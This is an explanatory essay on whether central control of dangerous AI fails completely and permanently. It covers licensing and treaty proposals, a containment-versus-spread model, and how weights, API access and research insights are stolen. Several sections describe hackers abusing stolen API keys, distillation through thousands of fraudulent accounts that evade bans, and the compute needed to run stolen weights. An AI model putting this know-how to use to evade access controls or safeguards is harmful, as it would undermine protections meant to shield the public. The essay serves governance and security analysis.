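# Do central AI control regimes fail completely and permanently?

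## Central control of dangerous AI and the claim that it is brittle

Under a central control regime for artificial intelligence, one body, or a few acting together, decides who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. The discussion is mostly about capabilities that help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons. The regime can be as small as a company that lends one model to chosen customers, or as large as a treaty organisation that monitors the world's supply of AI chips. Supporters argue that dangerous capabilities do less harm when few people or organisations have them. Critics reply that such control is brittle. Many arguments for spreading defence across society assume a strong version of this claim, that one theft or political takeover ends the protection everywhere and permanently.

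Much of what these regimes guard is a file containing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the service. If it publishes them, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the company cannot recall the copies.

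### Forms of central control

The simplest regime is one company restricting its own product. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and kept it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and to more than 40 other organisations, so that defenders would have a head start. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It gave a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic has restricted access to later versions too. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists Mythos 5.1 as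 open only to "a small set of vetted organizations".

Under a licensing regime, the state rather than the company decides whether a model may be trained or released. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes two points at which a regulator could make that decision. It could approve large training runs before they start, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, or it could wait for independent tests of the finished model and then decide whether to allow its release.

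The United States has moved toward licensing without enacting it. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 then came back worldwide. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) calls the outcome "an ad hoc licensing regime".

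Legislators have proposed formal versions of central control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) goes further and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency's head would also decide what counts as "advanced", according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

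A third form of central control concentrates development itself in a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project*, predicted that the leading American laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into an effort led by the US government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether this should happen but explains how it might. Under the Defense Production Act, the President could claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside the project could train a leading model, which would in effect ban such training without a law against it. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

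The largest proposals are international. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China through a joint executive council. Its rules would depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. So that compliance could be checked, the coalition would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Drawing on nuclear governance, Belfield proposes an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, backed by an agreement that only compliant countries may import the best chips.

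These arrangements control different things. Anthropic controls access to a model file and the service built on it, a licensing board controls who gets permission, and the treaty proposals would control chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, explains why the difference matters. Until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs. Afterwards, they would also have to monitor what existing chips are running, even in small clusters, and the paper warns that containment at that stage "may prove prohibitively difficult".

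### Distributed defence

The rival approach, distributed defence, leaves the capability less guarded and strengthens its possible targets. Many separate parties, such as software maintainers, hospitals and firms, protect against harm by patching programs, filtering malicious email and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, wherever the harm starts. Writers in this debate usually contrast resilience with nonproliferation, a policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models are all nonproliferation measures.

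Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, named one version of distributed defence d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that this means speeding up technologies that protect better than they attack, such as indoor air filtering, openly published vaccine designs and secure software, while ruling out protection that works by giving a central authority more power. He thinks defence and decentralization belong together because free political systems do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

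### Theft, capture and abuse

A central control regime can fail if an outsider or insider steals a copy of what it guards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no AI company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff.

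Capture happens when control of a regime passes to people who use it for their own ends, while its formal powers stay the same. Abuse is the misuse of those powers by people who hold them lawfully and have not taken the regime over. A minister who delays a licence to punish a company for its politics is abusing the licensing board. A faction that fills the board with loyalists and runs it for the faction's benefit has captured it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the suspicion that the June export controls, which followed a public dispute about military use of Anthropic's models, were an abuse.

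A regime can also lose its value without failing in any of these ways if outsiders build an equally capable model. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by six to nine months. This is a serious objection to central control, but it is about how long a working regime stays useful. Critics often conflate it with brittleness, which is about what happens when a regime breaks.

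### What the critics wrote

The fullest statement of the claim that central control is brittle is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Under the heading "Nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce and leads to single points of failure", they write that relying on nonproliferation "creates brittleness in the face of shocks". The shocks they name are leaked model weights, adversaries learning to train such models themselves, and the failure of alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its makers intend.

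Their "single points of failure" are models that many applications share, not stolen files. They argue that restrictions leave fewer companies selling models, so more applications run on the same one and a flaw in it exposes them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences closer to where attacks land. They grant that limiting AI to a handful of actors might be necessary if future AI were a superintelligence, far beyond human ability, but they reject that picture of AI and largely reject the policy with it.

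A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) put the point more sharply in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had defended extraordinary government action on AI: "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." They argue that if nonproliferation is the main defence, one technical breakthrough that makes training cheap could be enough to cause instability, above all in a society that has not invested in resilience. The damage, they write, will be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". Their reasoning seems to be that people who trust a dam build no flood defences below it, in which case the size of the disaster depends on that neglect as much as on the breach. They also concede that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run".

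Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in part, that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Belfield sees one in the supply chain for advanced AI chips. He reports that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. Both observations can be right, because Kapoor and Narayanan are thinking of techniques and finished models, which spread easily, while Belfield is thinking of the hardware for the largest training runs. Belfield admits that his scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for that hardware.

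Buterin instead objects that in centralised safety "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives three examples from Covid-19. Research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a political backlash that he thinks may last decades. He adds that any AI safety law would by default exempt the government's own military, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

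Yet Buterin would accept some central control. If he became convinced that legal liability was too weak, he would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week, and each authorisation would cover either every chip or none. Anyone who gained control of one body could therefore shut down all the chips but could not exempt an ally's. He calls the scheme a stopgap.

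### The argument in full

Put together and made explicit, the case against central control runs as follows:

1. Central control protects society through a single point.
2. When that point fails, all the protection goes at once.
3. Nobody can then restore it.
4. Distributed defence fails in parts, and the parts recover.
5. Therefore society should prefer distributed defence to central control.

None of the three works gives the argument in this form. Kapoor and Narayanan state premise 1 outright in 2026, and their 2025 essay comes close when it describes nonproliferation as control exercised at the most centralised level possible. Buterin does not assert it. He calls centralised control "a spectrum" and objects to what the people at the centre do. The premise is a fairly good description of a company guarding one file, but a rather poor one of the plan by Scher and colleagues, because that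 plan combines chip tracking, inspections, limits on research and protection for whistleblowers.

Premise 2, that a leak of one model would undo every other restriction, is only implied. The word "brittleness" and the image of a bursting dam suggest it, but neither essay argues for it. Premise 3, that a failed regime could not recover, has even less support. The closest statement is a remark in the 2025 essay that nobody can control the further spread of open-weight models, which is about copies of a file and gives little evidence about whether a regime could recover. Buterin's examples count against both premises. The World Health Organization was wrong about one question for years, but it continued its other work and eventually changed its position.

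The authors support premise 4 more openly. The 2026 essay describes how early internet worms "completely upset" the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, until better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws restored it. Buterin implies the premise when he asks for tools that keep people safe whoever is in charge. But the Windows worms in the 2025 essay fit the premise less well, because the many separate defenders ran the same software and so failed together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes present efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested", so the premise has not yet been established for AI.

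All three works reach this conclusion, but with different force. Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers in 2025 to reject nonproliferation, but in 2026 they "lean towards" ordinary policymaking and resilience, and Buterin keeps his emergency brake. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a society must choose between central control and resilience. The 2025 essay supports this assumption with its point about diverted attention, and the Stimson Center makes the same point about money. But the executive order of June 2026 included both kinds of measure. It provided for early government access to powerful models, as well as a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws and help for rural hospitals and community banks.

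The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which have the least support. Without them, premise 1 means only that a fault at the centre affects everyone, and someone could still fix it. The June export controls are a small example. A single order from one department led to the shutdown of two models for every customer in the world, and if the Stimson Center's suspicion is right, the order was an abuse of power. The department withdrew it after 18 days.

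## What "complete" and "irreversible" mean

The case against central control combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. Premise 2 is about how much protection a failure removes, and Premise 3 is about whether anyone can restore it. Engineers treat these questions separately. *Complete failure* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines the term as the loss of all required functions, while *partial failure* (2015) covers the loss of some of them. A third entry, *repairable item* (2015), adds that the conditions for repair can be economic as well as technical, so the same item may be repairable in one place but not in another.

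A central control regime fails completely if it no longer protects against any of the threats it was meant to protect against. If it still protects against some of them, the failure is partial. A failure is irreversible, or permanent, if nobody can restore the lost protection by any means then available.

Whether a failure is complete depends on what the regime was meant to do. Suppose a licensing board has to keep two models, one for hacking and one for biological design, away from criminals, hostile states and curious amateurs. It has six jobs, one for each model and group. If a foreign intelligence service steals the hacking model and doesn't share it, the board has failed at one of them. A company that restricts only one model could fail completely as soon as that model's weights appear online. The same leak would do less damage to the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because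 inspectors could still count chips and stop large training runs.

### Four kinds of failure

The two distinctions together give four kinds of failure. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly classified disasters by the size of the population they strike and whether that population can recover. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable, and genocide as local but terminal.

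*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make and causes extremely widespread harm, with no feasible way to defend against it effectively. If a regime existed only to keep one such design secret, and an employee published it, the failure would be complete, because the regime would have nothing left to do, and permanent, because it could not start again.

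A failure can also be complete but recoverable. For example, a court might strike down the law behind a licensing board because of a drafting error, stopping the board's work on every model at once. Four months later, the legislature might pass a corrected law that lets the board reopen with the same staff and powers.

A failure can be partial but permanent. Suppose a company guards several models and an old one leaks. If that model is good at attacking a type of industrial controller whose owners will never replace it, protection against those attacks is permanently lost, but the company's newer and more dangerous models are still on its own servers. A permanent loss is not necessarily a serious one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but calls for no special precautions (*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*,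 2008).

The mildest failure is both partial and recoverable. For example, a criminal might steal one approved customer's login and use a restricted model through the company's servers until the company cancels the login. This failure is partial because the controls on other customers keep working, and recoverable because the criminal never gets a copy of the weights.

Of these examples, only the published black ball satisfies both premise 2 and premise 3. The court case satisfies only premise 2 and the leaked old model only premise 3, so a critic who has shown one property still has to argue for the other.

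### The file, the protection and the harm

An "irreversible" failure of control may mean the loss of an object, usually a file, the loss of the regime's protection, or the harm done before that protection returns. Once a stranger has copied a file, its owner cannot make the stranger forget its contents or prove that no other copies exist.

Even if a leaked secret can't be recovered, its owner may be able to restore the protection it provided. A thief who copies a bank's list of passwords has the list forever, but the bank can make it worthless in an afternoon by changing the passwords. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. He writes that it could have been a black ball, but building one takes weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. A government whose blueprint has leaked can therefore still guard the material.

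Stolen model weights are also a copied file, and the copy is permanent whatever the model can do. Whether the harm can still be limited depends on whether there is something like the new password or the scarce uranium. For a model that finds software flaws, patches are a partial remedy. They stop the attacks that the thief has already found, but the thief can use the model to look for more, so defenders have to keep patching. For a model that gives instructions for making a pathogen, there may be no patch at all.

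The inference also fails in the other direction. In the court example, the protection disappeared for four months while every file stayed where it was.

Restoring a regime does not undo the harm done in the meantime. If criminals use a restricted model to shut down a hospital's computers and patients die, cancelling the criminals' access later does not reverse those deaths. Climate scientists face a similar problem with plans to let warming exceed a target and then bring temperatures back down. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) found that climate change and its risks after such an episode differ from those in a world that avoids it. Even so, lowering temperatures limits long-term risks, including sea-level rise, better than holding them steady.

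A short failure can be worse than a permanent one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, and then everything returns to normal (*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, 2023). With enough victims, the loss of value could be as large as that from human extinction. On a smaller scale, a ten-day breach during which somebody builds and releases a virus would do more damage than the permanent leak of a model barely better than those already free to download.

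### How long is permanent?

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles in which the idea of irreversibility played an important role and found that about three-quarters did not define it. They identified two senses. A change is irreversible in the categorical sense if it can never be reversed, as with extinction. It is irreversible in the relative sense if nobody can reverse it within the period that matters to people, even if it might reverse later. Sunstein also describes a relative sense, in which restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult "on a relevant timescale", and he suggests thinking of a continuum of cost instead of a sharp line.

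For AI the relevant timescale may be short. If open models trail the leading ones by six to nine months, as Nathan Lambert estimates, a company that takes two years to regain control of a model achieves almost nothing, because by then anyone can download an equally capable one. The same lag limits the harm from a permanent leak. If an equally capable model would have been free to download nine months later, society loses nine months of protection. Some strictly irreversible leaks are therefore less important than they sound, although nine months can matter a great deal to people trying to repair software or stockpile a vaccine.

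The literature on existential risk uses a stricter test, meant to pick out losses that last for the rest of history. For Bostrom, a risk is existential if it could wipe out humanity and any intelligent successors too early, or if it could do "permanent and drastic" damage to the good future they might have had. He calls a future irremediably flawed if it "cannot feasibly be subsequently put right", so a flaw that could be repaired only in theory still counts as irremediable.

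Bostrom also writes that even if civilisation collapsed completely after a nuclear war, one might expect people to rebuild it eventually, so a plausible story of permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. Premise 3 needs the same kind of explanation. A critic who says that a failed regime is gone for good should be able to name what stops the company, the legislature or the members of the treaty from rebuilding it. That is easy to do for a published black ball but hard for a licensing board that has lost a court case.

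Irreversibility should not require certainty, though. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. She argues that the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe, because it has shifted so much probability from good futures to bad ones. In another of her cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes it will fall. People living through a failure may therefore be wrong about its permanence in either direction. For a control regime, it makes more sense to ask how likely recovery is and how soon it would come.

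### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a separate reason to care about irreversibility, which applies even when the possible losses are modest. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in 1974 with the example of a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. The authorities can preserve the forest this year and log it next year, but not the reverse. If they expect to learn later what the forest is worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, now known as option value, because it lets them use what they learn.

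The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* gives numbers for a similar choice between forest and farmland. Preserving the forest first and farming the land afterwards is worth 140. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable, but 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who must decide in advance how to use the land in the second period should choose preservation, which is worth 190 on average. If the owner can wait for the information, they will preserve a valuable forest and farm an ordinary one, for an average of 230. The option value is the difference between these averages, 40.

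Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = E[max] − max[E]

The first term is the expected value of making the best choice after learning the facts. The second is the highest expected value of any choice made beforehand. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting or cannot postpone the decision.

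Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like logging a forest. A company that withholds the weights can still publish them later if tests go well, but it cannot take them back once they are out. Anthropic kept this choice open when it withheld Mythos Preview. If a thief puts the weights online before the tests are finished, the company loses that choice.

This gives central control only limited support, because every option in a decision can carry irreversible losses, as Sunstein warns. Measures against climate change, for example, may increase the use of nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. An agency strong enough to hold back dangerous models might itself be hard to abolish, especially if its leaders gained lasting political control. Waiting also has drawbacks, since hospitals and software maintainers go without the withheld model while the company tests it. Option value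 favours whichever arrangement is easier to leave, and that depends on how each one fails.

### A race between containment and spread

If recovery from a breach is possible but uncertain, its chances depend largely on speed. In a simple model, every breach is a race between containment and spread. Containment means limiting the consequences of a breach by withdrawing access, repairing systems or blocking use. Spread is the process by which a stolen capability reaches so many people that no available measure can restore the protection.

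Let c be the rate at which containment succeeds and s the rate at which spread becomes unstoppable. If containment takes 10 days on average, c is 1/10 per day. If spread takes 90 days on average, s is 1/90 per day. On any given day of the race, containment is nine times as likely to finish as spread is. The chance that it finishes first is

c / (c + s) = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/90) = 0.9

So the regime contains 90 percent of breaches in time, and the other 10 percent become lasting losses. If breaches occur once every five years on average, lasting losses occur once every 50 years. Over ten years, the expected number of lasting losses is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent.

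Premise 3 amounts to setting c at zero, so that every breach is final. The expected number of lasting losses in ten years is then two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), about 86 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the gap between 18 and 86 percent shows how much of the pessimism about central control can come from ignoring containment.

| Average containment time | Average spread time | Breaches per year | Contained in time | Chance of a lasting loss in ten years |
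|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90 days | 0.2 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 days | 45 days | 0.2 | 82% | 30% |
| 5 days | 90 days | 0.2 | 95% | 10% |
| 10 days | 90 days | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Never | 90 days | 0.2 | 0% | 86% |

If the spread time halves, perhaps because thieves find buyers faster, the ten-year risk rises from 18 to about 30 percent. If the containment time halves instead, the risk falls to about 10 percent, almost exactly what it would be if the regime prevented half of all breaches. If both times halve, the risk stays at 18 percent, because only their ratio matters.

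In this model, a lasting loss means permanently losing whatever the breached part of the regime protected. That could be one old AI model or everything, so the 18 percent figure measures permanence but not completeness. It also excludes harm done during the race. At these rates, a race lasts nine days on average, whoever wins, so two breaches in a decade would expose society for about 18 days even if the regime contained both.

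The model assumes constant rates, so spread is as likely on the first day after a theft as on the hundredth. In reality, some thieves publish sooner than others. Suppose half of them publish what they stole immediately and the other half wait 180 days on average. The overall average is still 90 days, but the regime now contains only 47 percent of breaches, and the ten-year risk rises to about 65 percent. An average spread time is therefore of little use unless one also knows how many thieves want to publish. Rates can also change over the years as attackers get better tools or the regime learns from its mistakes.

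The model also assumes that breaches are independent of one another, but two groups may get in through the same flaw in the same week. If breaches always came in pairs, at the same overall rate, and the regime could handle both at full speed, the ten-year risk would hardly change, at 17 percent. If its staff had to divide their time and needed 20 days for each, the risk would be about 28 percent. Dependence is worse when the breach disables the response. For example, an intruder might shut off the alarms before copying the file. The model suits political capture less well than theft, because in a capture the people responsible for containment may have caused the breach, and c could be close to zero from the start.

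The assumption most likely to fail is that somebody notices every breach at once. If it always takes a month to discover a theft, more than a quarter of races are over before containment begins. The regime then contains 64 percent of breaches, and the chance of a lasting loss within ten years is about 51 percent. If the regime discovers most thefts immediately but never learns of one in five, that chance is about 43 percent. In both cases the response team still takes an average of 10 days once it starts work.

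## What a thief gets and what can be taken back

A thief may gain access to a model that still runs on an AI company's servers, or train another model on its answers to give it similar abilities, a technique called distillation. A thief may also copy the model's weights or learn the research methods and findings behind them. The company's chances of noticing, containing and reversing the loss differ in each case.

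| What the thief gets | Can the owner notice? | Can the owner contain it? | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Usually, from unusual activity | Yes, by cancelling the login or key | Yes |
| Abilities copied by distillation | Often, from patterns across many accounts | Partly, by slowing the collection of answers | No |
| Model weights | Perhaps, while the file is leaving | Only indirectly | No |
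| Research methods and findings | Rarely | Mostly by preparing beforehand | No |

### Access to a hosted model

Stolen access usually means a stolen login or API key (a code that lets a customer's software use the model). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. They took one victim's API keys from its software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's systems.

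Anthropic disrupted the operation. Cancelling a key fully restores the protection, but three weeks is a long time for an attacker. In another break-in, the group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and cancelling a key doesn't help a company whose customer records have already been stolen.

### Distillation

Withdrawing access also doesn't remove the answers a customer has already saved. AI companies often distil their own models, using the models' answers to train smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do the same with a model it has no right to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

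Each request could look innocent. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at synchronized times.

Blocking the accounts was harder than finding them. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and tracked it through to the launch of MiniMax's model, but did not prevent the launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within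 24 hours.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies that had been copying American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It reports that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only a few months earlier. When a provider blocks one route to its models, the distillers' software automatically switches to another.

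The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which may be too strong. Its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent, because it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) attributes DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power at least partly to better algorithms, with distillation as one of several techniques. If this is right, ending illicit distillation completely would slow such companies but not stop them.

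In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an equivalent 10- to 100-fold reduction in the reasoning tokens collected, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem. It attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to that reasoning.

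A reduction of this size could matter a great deal. If a campaign used to gather enough data in three months, it would take 30 months at a tenth of the old rate and 25 years at a hundredth, by which time the copied model would be long out of date. This assumes that distillers find no other source of data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to buying other people's conversations with the model as a source that is harder to close off.

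Distillers keep the data they have already collected and any models trained on it. Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls on chips still limit what distillers can do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, but its reasoning is sound within limits. A regime that controls both access and chips can lose some control over access while still restricting chips.

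### Model weights

A thief who copies the weights has the complete model and does not have to train a substitute. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, the thief can run the model immediately and retrain it for other purposes without new research. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make the model. The developer cannot see the thief's queries or filter the answers, as it could if the thief had stolen only an API key.

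Weights have leaked in at least two confirmed cases, though neither model was the best of its day. In March 2023 somebody posted LLaMA on the message board 4chan after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model.

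No theft of a current frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to keep quiet and the victim might never find out. Weight files are large and take time to transfer, which gives the owner some chance of noticing a theft in progress, but thieves can shorten the transfer by compressing the file.

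### What still limits a thief with the weights

The owner cannot recall the copy, so containment depends on how much the thief can do with it. The first obstacle is computing power. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 13 to hold the model. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, 13 chips would cost about $400,000. Renting them for a few days would cost a small fraction of that.

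This is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but a modest one for a criminal group. It limits the scale of use more than it prevents use. Someone who wanted an answer to one dangerous question would need the 13 chips for an afternoon. A gang that wanted thousands of copies of the model attacking different companies at once would need far more chips, and its suppliers might notice.

Running a stolen model also takes skill. The thief has to get the software working across many chips, often without the developer's tools, and then know what to do with the results. Ordinary AI models are reducing the skill required. In the misuse cases that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, individual hackers attacked several victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A thief could similarly use a public model to get a stolen one running.

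The threat of legal action works best against people with something to lose. A cloud company that knowingly hosted stolen weights would risk prosecution and lawsuits, and so would a startup that sold a product based on them. The threat is weaker against a criminal whose government won't extradite suspects, and very weak against a government agency. It also does little to stop someone from posting the weights anonymously, although it may discourage respectable businesses from using them afterwards.

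A stolen copy also becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the stolen model two years after the theft would take an eighth of the computing power its makers used. The stolen copy would then give the thief very little that others could not get.

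A stolen model gives the thief less of an advantage as it ages, though the model itself gets no worse. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix the software flaws that the old one would exploit, but its instructions for making a pathogen remain just as dangerous even if a newer model could write better ones.

All these limits are therefore weak if one use is enough for a catastrophe. The model can run on a few rented chips, its explanations make up for some of the user's ignorance, and prosecution comes too late. The remaining protection comes mostly from outside the AI regime, such as the difficulty of getting biological materials and working with them in a laboratory.

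A state can overcome the same limits. It has engineers and chips, no foreign court can easily punish it, and it can use the model before the copy becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers as roughly equal to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. Spending $400,000 on chips would take up a small part of such a budget.

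A state that steals a valuable model probably wants to keep it from everyone else, in which case the failure is only partial. An amateur with fewer resources could do more lasting damage to the regime by publishing the file, because anyone who can afford the chips can then run the model.

### Research methods and findings

A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but it cannot confine its researchers' knowledge that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and several people's heads at the same time. Some of the most valuable insights are also the shortest. Participants in RAND's study thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through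 an overheard phone call or party conversation.

In the study, 20 experts judged which kinds of attacker could use each route to an insight. They thought even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most concerned about people who give information away, often by accident. Such losses are hard to detect because a conversation leaves no unusual network traffic. The experts' judgments are about what could happen and do not show how often it does.

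What a thief gains depends on what else the thief has. Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A training method is useful only to somebody who also has data, engineers and enough computing power to train a model, though a thief without these can sell the method to somebody who has them. For a well-equipped developer, the method may be worth more than any single model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. A rival who had learned the technique before it was published could have improved every model it trained from then on.

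Nobody can take back a stolen idea, so the owner has to limit the loss in advance. The RAND researchers mainly recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge among groups so that few people know all of it. A spy in one group then learns only one part, so the failure is partial. But compartmentalization also makes research harder, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The strictest version would forbid remote work on the most sensitive ideas, restrict travel and house staff on site. The experts mostly agreed that strong security would need measures like these, but disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption.

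Stolen insights can also lose their value, because a better method may replace them or another laboratory may discover the same thing independently. The RAND researchers write that some advantages last only weeks and others could last years.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some findings are dangerous even without further AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

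Part of the secret was already public. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in current use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. An adversary therefore knows there is something to find. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a rival with a strong enough model could find them without stealing anything.

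Anthropic had treated earlier findings differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them let other researchers study them without giving criminals a system to attack.

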